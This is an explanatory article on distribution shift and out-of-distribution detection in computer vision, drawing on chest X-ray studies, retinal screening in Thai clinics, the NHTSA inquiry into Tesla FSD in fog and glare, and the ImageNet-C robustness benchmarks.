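# Naturally occurring distribution shift and the case for out-of-distribution detection in vision systems

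## What is an out-of-distribution input, and when is it a safety problem?

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a machine-learning model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. In computer vision the inputs are images, and the difference often arises unintentionally, such as when a hospital replaces a scanner, fog settles on a road, a website compresses its uploads, or an animal absent from the training photographs walks past a camera. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one from a different distribution than the training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution, or ordinary.

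OOD detection is the attempt to recognise unfamiliar inputs as they arrive, so that a person or a safer procedure can take over from the model. Statisticians have looked for outliers for decades, but the deep-learning version is recent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the name to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The usual case for detection is that vision models lose accuracy on shifted images and their outputs do not plainly reveal the loss, so a system that depends on such a model needs some way to detect it. Experiments can test these claims once the terms are clear.

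### One classifier and its assumption

Developers building a small classifier to sort photographs into cats and dogs might collect 10,000 photographs and label each one. They use most of them as training data and hold back the rest as test data. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its answers mostly match the labels on the training data. If the model then gets 97% of the test photographs right, the developers expect it to get about 97% right in use.

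That expectation rests on an assumption about the joint distribution P(X,Y), which describes how often each combination of image X and correct label Y occurs. The developers assume that P(X,Y) is the same in training and in use, and that each photograph is drawn from it independently. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under this assumption, the average error on the training examples approaches the error on the whole distribution as the number of examples grows, so a model that minimises the first comes close to minimising the second. If the assumption is false, this result is no longer guaranteed.

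Testing on the held-back photographs cannot check the assumption, because they come from the same collection as the training photographs. If every dog in that collection sits on grass, a model that has partly learned to recognise grass will still score well.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

The joint distribution of images X and labels Y factors as P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X). P(X) describes which images occur, and P(Y|X) describes which label is correct for a given image.

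Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes while the relationship between images and labels, P(Y|X), stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on photographs of dogs on grass and later shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", which the model can still predict.

Under semantic shift, an image shows a class the model has no label for. For example, a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" will mislabel a fox. Researchers disagree on how to define this shift formally. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y|X). For example, a pointed, dog-like face used to mean "dog" and may now mean "fox". Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it through a change in P(Y), the frequency of the labels, and so does *From Local Geometry to Global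 Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026). Read literally, the P(Y) definition is too broad, because P(Y) also changes when an animal shelter takes in more cats than usual, even though the model has a label for cats. Detection research concentrates on classes the model has no label for.

An image can show semantic and covariate shift at once, as a pencil sketch of a fox does for a classifier trained on photos of cats and dogs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) therefore treats the two as independent axes. Shifts also vary in their distance from the training classes. For this classifier, a fox is a near shift and an airplane is a far one. Near shifts are generally harder to detect because the new class closely resembles the training classes.

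The label "out-of-distribution" hides these differences. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the bare definition "different in distribution" and distinguish four meanings of the term. They worry that people will mistake progress on one narrow kind of OOD data for progress on all of it. The term is also hard to apply to a single image, because a distribution describes a collection and one image rarely proves which collection it came from. A foggy picture of a dog might be a rare example from the training distribution or a common one from a different distribution. Whoever builds a detector therefore has to decide what counts as the training distribution before anyone can judge whether the detector's output is correct.

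### Natural and adversarial shifts

A natural shift arises without an adversary, from changes in sensors, weather, places, people or time. Many natural shifts consist of natural transformations, the kinds of changes that ordinary use produces without altering an image's correct label, such as blur, fog, rotation or compression. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C imitate these transformations with algorithms.

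To create an adversarial example, an attacker starts from a photograph that the model classifies correctly and searches for a change that turns the answer from "dog" to "cat", usually within a strict limit on how much any pixel may change. The correct label stays the same, so Yang and colleagues count adversarial examples as covariate shift. In practice they are a different problem from natural shifts such as fog, which affect images regardless of the model's weak points, because the attacker selects changes that exploit those weak points. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, retain only 0–10% accuracy under such attacks unless their developers have added a defence. It also reports that on several other shifts, accuracy rises in a regular line with accuracy on ordinary images, so a model's accuracy under attack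 is a poor guide to its accuracy in fog.

### Confidence, scores and thresholds

For each photograph the network computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With a logit of a for "dog" and b for "cat", the probability of "dog" is

p(dog) = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

The class with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. Logits of 2 and 1 give a confidence of 73%, and raising the first logit to 4 increases it to 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that a small addition to a logit can change the output substantially because the exponential grows so fast. The probabilities must also sum to 1 over the classes the model has, so the cat-and-dog classifier has to assign at least 50% to one of its two classes even when the image shows an airplane.

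Meaningless input can therefore easily produce high confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, compared with 86% on real digits that it got wrong. Yet its confidence was usually even higher on digits it recognised correctly, and a detector that only compared confidences ranked a digit above a noise image about 90% of the time. A confidence of 91% is not very informative by itself, but it is more useful when compared with the same model's confidence on ordinary inputs.

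A detector uses that comparison to score each image, and flags the image when its score passes a threshold. One of the simplest scores is 1 minus the confidence, so a higher score means a more unusual image. The table shows this score for ten photographs, using invented numbers.

| Photograph | Source | Model's answer | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | ordinary | cat (right) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
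| Dog on grass | ordinary | dog (right) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Dog with a ball | ordinary | dog (right) | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Fox | OOD, semantic | dog (wrong) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Cat at a window | ordinary | cat (right) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Sleeping dog | ordinary | dog (right) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Dog in fog | OOD, covariate | dog (right) | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Cat behind a curtain | ordinary | dog (wrong) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
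| Blurred cat | OOD, covariate | dog (wrong) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Airplane | OOD, semantic | cat (wrong) | 0.55 | 0.45 |

At a threshold of 0.20, the detector flags two of the four OOD images, the airplane and the blurred cat, for a true positive rate of 50%. It also wrongly flags one of the six ordinary images, the cat behind the curtain, for a false positive rate of 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 catches the foggy dog as well but adds a second false positive, which raises the rates to 75% and 33%. To catch the fox, the threshold must drop below 0.04, and the detector then flags half of the ordinary images.

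Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC is also the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ordinary one. The four OOD inputs and six ordinary images in the table form 24 pairs. The airplane and the blurred cat each outrank all six ordinary images, the foggy dog outranks five, and the fox outranks three, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. Ranking at random would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

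AUROC summarises how well a detector ranks images without requiring a threshold, but Hendrycks and Gimpel caution against relying on it when one class is far larger than the other. Suppose that one photograph in 1,000 is OOD, and that a detector catches 95% of OOD images and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. It will raise more than fifty false alarms for every true one. Some papers instead report FPR@95, the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones. These papers treat ordinary images as the positive class, and a lower FPR@95 is better.

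The table also shows that being out-of-distribution is different from being misclassified. The cat behind the curtain counts as a false alarm, although the model misclassified it and a warning would have been useful. At a threshold of 0.20, the foggy dog counts as a miss, although the model classified it correctly. Grouping the same ten scores by whether the model was right changes the AUROC to 21/24, or 0.88. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs as two related problems, and a result on one does not establish a result on the other.

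### Generalising and detecting

A system can respond well to a shifted image by generalising, which means still answering correctly, or by detecting, which means recognising that its answer shouldn't be trusted. Ideally, it would still label the dog in fog "dog". No correct answer is available for the fox, so the system can only respond well by detecting it. Yang and colleagues find the same division in the research literature, which mostly uses covariate shift to test generalisation and semantic shift to test detection. Their example of detection is a food classifier that should reject users' selfies instead of labelling them as food.

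Under mild covariate shift, the aim of generalising can conflict with the aim of detecting the shift. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many users would rather have a model that copes with noisy images, or with images from another hospital, than one that merely flags them as different. They also point out that engineers design networks and training procedures to keep the output the same when an image shifts in harmless ways, so a detector that uses this output relies on a signal that good engineering removes. The objection is strong where the model keeps answering correctly, since an alarm there only wastes time. It is weaker when a shift such as thick fog causes errors, because generalisation has then failed and the failure needs to be detected.

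### From a wrong answer to an accident

Distribution shift becomes a safety problem when the model errs, nothing signals the error, and a person or machine acts on the answer. If the cat-and-dog classifier controlled a pet door that unlocks for dogs, the fox it labels "dog" with 96% confidence would get into the house. A detector that flagged the image could keep the door shut. If the same software were only sorting a photo album, the mistake would put one picture in the wrong folder.

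*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, is an early statement of this view. One of its five problems is robustness to distributional shift, the concern being that a system will make bad decisions, "particularly silent and unpredictable bad decisions", on inputs unlike its training data. The researchers had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. They suggest that a medical classifier could likewise give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody sends the case to a doctor, and that an office-cleaning robot that has never encountered a pet could wash one with soap.

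The agenda describes a model that learns from a distribution p0 and then works on a possibly different distribution p*, where labelled data are scarce or absent. It sets two goals for this model. The model should often perform well on p* (generalisation), and it should recognise when it is performing badly (detection), so that it can act conservatively or ask a person.

It also explains why theory alone does not achieve the first goal. If P(Y|X) stays fixed, developers can weight each training example by p*(x)/p0(x), so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more, and estimate the model's performance there. But the estimate is highly unstable unless the two distributions are close, because otherwise few or no training images resemble the new ones. Developers also can't test whether P(Y|X) has stayed fixed without labels from the new conditions. Amodei and colleagues consider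 this especially troubling for safety, because an assumption that fails unnoticed produces the silent errors they want to prevent. They write that most machine-learning systems come with an "extremely brittle implicit contract" that guarantees good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical, which is rare in practice and hard to check.

A vision system can fail on familiar inputs as well as unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) considers a traffic-sign recogniser for cars on the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training set may contain too few examples of it. The recogniser may also fail to learn a third sign that is in the training set, because of how the developers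 tuned the training. A detector that looks only for departures from the training data has no basis for flagging this third sign.

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras, and a degradation-detection system is supposed to alert the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs them. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, from March 2026, the US road-safety regulator has raised its inquiry, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to its highest level. In nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, the detection system did not recognise the impairment until it was too late. Tesla later updated the system, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. An investigation is not a finding of defect. The regulator also describes the conditions as common on the road, so the images may well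 have resembled ones in Tesla's training data.

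## Why do deployed vision systems meet inputs unlike their training data?

Training images come from particular places and cameras over a limited period, but the system trained on them usually runs in more places and for longer. Developers can foresee some of the resulting differences, such as nightfall, and collect images to cover them. Others come from details nobody thought to record, such as how one hospital department stores its files, and can stay hidden until somebody looks through the images by hand.

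### Sources of natural shift

The differences begin with how training images are chosen. Tamang and colleagues illustrate biased selection with a handwriting dataset whose makers discard illegible characters, though the system's users will still write them. Hodge and colleagues note that some images are too expensive or too dangerous to collect. A car maker, for example, cannot send test drivers into pile-ups in fog to photograph them.

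Selection can also affect the test data, which hides the problem. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. All the photographs were "gradable", meaning clear enough for a diagnosis. Developers learn very little from such a test about the algorithm's accuracy on unclear photographs.

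Changing the camera alters every image, because each camera has its own resolution, colours and noise. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven camera models in the Thai programme, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. A single camera also changes with use. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that begin to blur images and mountings that wear and let the sensor vibrate.

Who takes the picture also matters. MDedge, a medical news site, reports on a study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary-care sites were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics employed a photographer trained in eye imaging, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. The two kinds of site also saw different patients, so training may not explain the whole gap.

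Weather and light can change within minutes. A car that has driven well all morning may leave a tunnel and face a low sun. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a model trained on daytime images and then used at night, and of rain or fog heavier than the maximum the designers anticipated. Fog varies in density, so developers who include some foggy images in the training data have covered only the densities those images show.

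Software resizes, crops and compresses each image before the model receives it. The model learns from images processed by one version of this software, and an update can shift every later image away from the training data even when the scene and the camera are the same. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar fault outside vision, in which each part works as intended but one module calculates a temperature in Celsius and the rest of the system reads it as Fahrenheit.

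Over time, institutions undergo all of these changes as they replace equipment, treat different patients and revise their procedures. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. Its AUC, which is the AUROC for ranking X-rays with the disease above those without it, was 0.76 on the original set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on another that ran until January 2022. But the two collection periods overlap by more than ten months, so the passage of time may not be the cause. The researchers therefore divided the original data into training and test sets in 200 new ways to check whether the first division had given an unrepresentative score.

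Finally, some objects are too rare for a dataset to cover well. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays, of which only 501 were labeled "hernia". At one hospital, they trained software to label the X-rays from their written reports, but hernias appeared too rarely in the 405 example reports for the software to learn the condition, so they searched the reports for the word "hernia" instead. Jalopnik notes that Tesla's driver-assistance software has failed to stop at railroad crossings and for stopped school buses. An average driver encounters both far less often than traffic lights, but the failures alone do not show that a shortage of training images caused them.

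### Why rarity does not protect a large fleet

Suppose that a condition occurs on 1 trip in 100,000. A person who makes two trips a day would meet it about once in 137 years. A fleet that makes 50,000 trips a day makes 350,000 in a week, and if the trips are independent, the probability that none of them meets the condition is

(1 − 1/100,000)^350,000 ≈ e^(−3.5) ≈ 0.03.

The fleet therefore has about a 97% chance of meeting the condition at least once in a given week. It meets the condition 3.5 times a week on average, or about 180 times a year.

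Ordinary testing would probably miss the condition. A random sample of 10,000 trips has a 10% chance of containing it. Even if the model failed every time, its overall failure rate would rise by 0.001 percentage points, too little to notice in an average. There are also many rare conditions. If 1,000 unrelated ones each occurred on 1 trip in 100,000, about 1 trip in 100 would meet at least one of them, or 500 trips a day for this fleet.

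The assumption that trips are independent is more accurate for a sofa that has fallen onto one road than for fog, which affects many trips at once. If all trips on a given day shared the same conditions, the fleet would meet the rare condition on one day in 100,000, and all 50,000 trips that day would meet it. The probability of meeting it in a given week would then be 0.007% rather than 97%, although the long-run average would still be 3.5 encounters a week. Real weather falls somewhere between full independence and this extreme.

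The calculation counts encounters, which may not lead to errors. If the model handled the condition correctly nine times in ten, this fleet would make an error on it about once every three weeks. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of an error and on whether anything in the system reveals it.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia classifier still works at a hospital that supplied none of its training images. They used X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on images not used in training.

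Three of the five comparisons showed a significant drop in AUC. The model trained at NIH scored 0.750 on new patients there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The model trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 there to 0.717 at NIH, and the model trained on both hospitals fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. The two single-hospital models did not score significantly lower in Indiana, but the images there included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a moderate loss.

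A drop like this can arise partly because one hospital's X-rays are harder to read than another's. Comparing two models on the same images rules out that explanation. On the Mount Sinai images, the NIH model scored 0.107 below the Mount Sinai model. On the NIH images, the Mount Sinai model scored 0.033 below the NIH model, but the confidence intervals overlap. Training elsewhere therefore clearly reduced accuracy at Mount Sinai, while the evidence at NIH is weaker.

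The score of 0.931 is odd, because the same model reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was higher because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays carried the label, than at NIH, where only 1.2% did. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would therefore do well on the combined set. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from NIH, so the rule correctly orders about 73% of random pairs containing one image of each kind. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule orders them correctly half the time by chance. Its AUC is therefore roughly 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

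A classifier can use the rule only if it recognises the hospital, which turned out to be easy. A network that the researchers trained to do this identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in scanning, processing or compression leave traces across the whole image.

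Another network could distinguish images taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The researchers learned only later, when they looked through the images themselves, that the two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive held the emergency images in inverted colours, with air in white. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8% in the emergency department, so even a model built for one hospital could learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease.

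Even if a model can recognise which hospital an image came from, a pneumonia classifier may not use that information. Zech and colleagues tested whether it does with five training cohorts, each of 10,000 NIH patients and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
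|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better the model scored at the training hospitals and the worse it scored in Indiana. The small number of Indiana cases makes each Indiana score uncertain, but the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana was significant in all four cohorts with unequal rates. Since the cohorts differed only in how the cases were divided, this is good evidence that the imbalance caused the gap.

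The cause is less clear for the models trained at a single hospital, because they could not have learned to tell hospitals apart during training. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, because Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Similar images could therefore receive different labels at different hospitals, so the shift was not purely covariate. Zech and colleagues write that they could not fully separate these factors.

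The classifiers produced a probability for every X-ray, wherever it came from, and the study included no OOD detector to warn doctors about unfamiliar images. The network that recognised hospitals suggests that the images contain enough information for such a detector. However, that network was trained on labelled images from all three hospitals, whereas an OOD detector has to flag images from a hospital absent from its training data.

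### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

Google tested a system in Thailand that refused images. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the country had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. Google's model could identify signs of diabetic retinopathy with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result within ten minutes.

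For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the system. The developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain quality. In the clinics, nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

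MIT Technology Review reports that the clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or with little time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected picture showed no disease. Slow internet connections, a fault of the service unrelated to distribution shift, made the delays worse. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* gives an upload time of 60 to 90 seconds per image. One nurse described managing only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

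The shift in this case was in image quality, and the system detected it. A rejected image is not evidence that the model would have given a wrong answer, because the check responds to picture quality and a dim photograph may still show a healthy eye. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, writes that clinicians differ over which images they can grade, depending on their equipment and experience. The researchers identified lighting as a cause by observing the clinics directly over eight months of visits, but these observations do not show how many rejections better lighting would have prevented.

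Beede explains that the team responded by having eye specialists review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of automatically referring every such patient. Patients could then avoid unnecessary journeys without the model having to diagnose from poor images.

Later evidence from Thailand is more favourable to the model. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020, with specialists checking every image. The model was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, and ungradable images were one of four grounds for referral. Retinal Physician's 2026 review, *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, reports that between 8% and 39% of images in the Thai programme were rejected. If that range reflects differences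 between clinics, an average of about a fifth would not reliably predict the rate at a new clinic. The field tests therefore suggest that the model is accurate on most of the images it accepts, but that many patients could not use the service on the first attempt. Google has since reported that the model has supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide.

In a newer example, from breast screening, developers planned for differences between sites. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a test at 12 screening sites in London, in which the system analysed mammograms without influencing patients' care. The researchers ran automatic eligibility checks and monitored the incoming images for distribution shift. They also tracked the recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, and adjusted the model's threshold to local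 conditions. A change in the recall rate can reveal a problem that affects many patients at a site, but identifying a single mammogram on which the model is about to fail would require a check on each image.

### Driver assistance in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has a detection system for this purpose, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how well it performs. NHTSA opened the case on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covers an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, from CarComplaints.com, describes the crashes. In one, a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3 cars, and one report alleges an injury.

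On 18 March 2026, the agency moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of its inquiry (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis focuses on whether the system can detect that poor visibility has reduced its performance and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The inquiry now covers cars up to the 2026 model year. EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the agency plans to examine six incidents in addition to the nine crashes already counted.

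In these crashes, the view of the road changed and the detection system did not respond in time. EcoloAuto reports that, according to the agency, the software also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had switched from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, so there was no radar to compensate when the cameras' view was poor.

These findings concern individual crashes, and the agency has not reached a conclusion about the product. NHTSA writes that the data "raise concerns" about the detection system, but it has not established that a timely warning would have prevented the crashes. Nine crashes also don't give a failure rate, which would require the number of trips FSD completed safely in similar conditions. The count may also be too low. According to Jalopnik, Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented the company from identifying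 crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

The case was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for further information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) and still described the failure to warn drivers as "potential". Electrek, a trade publication, writes that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027. It adds that this analysis has historically been the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. To establish that distribution shift caused the crashes, investigators would also have to compare the camera images with Tesla's training data, which may already contain many similar images.

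## How much accuracy do models lose under simulated noise, blur and weather?

Field cases such as the chest X-rays and the Tesla crashes seldom isolate one cause, because equipment, people and surroundings tend to change together. Researchers can isolate a cause by altering labeled photographs with an algorithm and testing a trained model on both versions. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after the algorithm adds fog, so if accuracy falls, the fog is responsible. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) turned this procedure into a standard test called ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They had introduced the test a year earlier in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018).

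### The construction of ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images used for testing. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 simulated corruptions, in four groups, to the validation images.

| Group | Simulated corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the random arrival of light at the sensor, bit errors |
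| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a frosted window, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing toward an object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow, ice on a lens or window, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour, stretching of small regions, enlargement of a small image, file compression |

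Each corruption has five severities, from barely noticeable to destructive. This makes 75 altered versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the algorithm varies the effect between images, so each photograph gets its own fog pattern. The researchers saved the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with simulated noise also has slight compression damage.

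Developers could score well by applying the same 15 algorithms to their training images, but the score would then be a poor measure of how the model handles corruptions they had not foreseen. The 2018 version therefore forbids training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version discourages it and asks researchers to state whether they did it, but allows training with other distortions. Developers can adjust a model before the final test using four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich provide, including "spatter", which imitates rain or mud on a lens.

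"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" defines corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs. The paper's benchmark, ImageNet-C, gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, so its average does not predict how much accuracy a model will lose on any particular camera. For example, snow counts as much as poor focus, even if the camera is inside a warehouse.

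### Corruption Error and Relative Corruption Error

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. To put the corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. If E(s,c) is the share of images a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) is the same share for AlexNet, the Corruption Error is

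CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)].

The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and a lower value is better.

A model can lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate on all images, clean ones included. The Relative Corruption Error removes this effect by subtracting each model's error on clean images:

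Relative CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c) − 5·E(clean)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c) − 5·A(clean)].

Suppose a baseline network gets 40% of clean images and 80% of corrupted images wrong, while a newer network gets 20% and 60% wrong. The newer network's Corruption Error is 60/80, or 75%. Its Relative Corruption Error is (60 − 20)/(80 − 40), or 100%. The newer network makes fewer errors in both conditions, but corruption raises each network's error rate by 40 percentage points.

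### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

The real results followed almost the same pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs and averaged the 15 relative errors into a Relative mCE.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% | 117.9% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
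| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6% | 111.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50 (2015), clean error fell by almost half and mCE fell by about a quarter, but Relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

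These scores can be converted to ordinary error rates using AlexNet's published errors. AlexNet misclassifies an average of about 79% of images across all corruptions and severities, 35 points more than on clean images. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61%, a rise of 37 points. Noise is hardest for ResNet-50, with an average error of about 74%, followed by blur at 65%. Weather and digital corruptions both average about 54%, although the error for brightness alone is only 32%.

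Whether ResNet-50 is more robust than AlexNet depends partly on the measure. ResNet-50 keeps about 51% of its clean accuracy under corruption, while AlexNet keeps about 37%, so ResNet-50 is clearly more robust by this ratio. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) uses the same ratio to compare later models. However, the two models lose about the same number of percentage points, and AlexNet has less accuracy to lose because it already misclassifies 43.5% of clean images. The loss in points is more relevant to a developer who relies on the ordinary test score, because it measures how much that score overstates accuracy on corrupted images.

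The conclusion also applies only to the networks in the table. In the same paper, ResNeXt-50, a modified ResNet, had a clean error of 22.9%, only one point below ResNet-50, but its mCE was 68.2% and its Relative mCE 88.6%. The larger ResNeXt-101 reached 62.2% and 80.1%. So some changes in design and size did reduce the accuracy lost to corruption. Removing noise from every image with a standard algorithm made ResNet-50 worse, raising its mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the algorithm also smoothed away useful detail. Later models trained on far more data lose less accuracy on the same images.

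### Unstable answers under tiny changes

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which tests whether a model's prediction stays the same when an image changes very slightly. It uses ten kinds of perturbation to turn validation photographs into sequences of more than 30 frames. In one kind, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame, and in others it slowly rotates, brightens or changes size. A person can still easily recognise every frame.

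The flip probability is the share of steps at which the model's answer changes. For m sequences of n frames, where f(x(i,j)) is the model's answer to frame j of sequence i,

FP = (1 / (m(n − 1))) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(x(i,j)) ≠ f(x(i,j−1))],

with j running from 2 to n. The bracket equals 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it stays the same. In the noise sequences the frames have no natural order, so the formula compares each noisy frame with the clean first frame.

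When the size of the object changed gradually, ResNet-18 changed its answer at 15.6% of the steps, or between four and five times in 30 steps on average. AlexNet changed its answer at 23.5% of the steps. To summarise all ten perturbations, the researchers divided each model's rate of change, called its flip probability, by AlexNet's and averaged the results, which gave 72.8% for ResNet-18 and 58.0% for ResNet-50.

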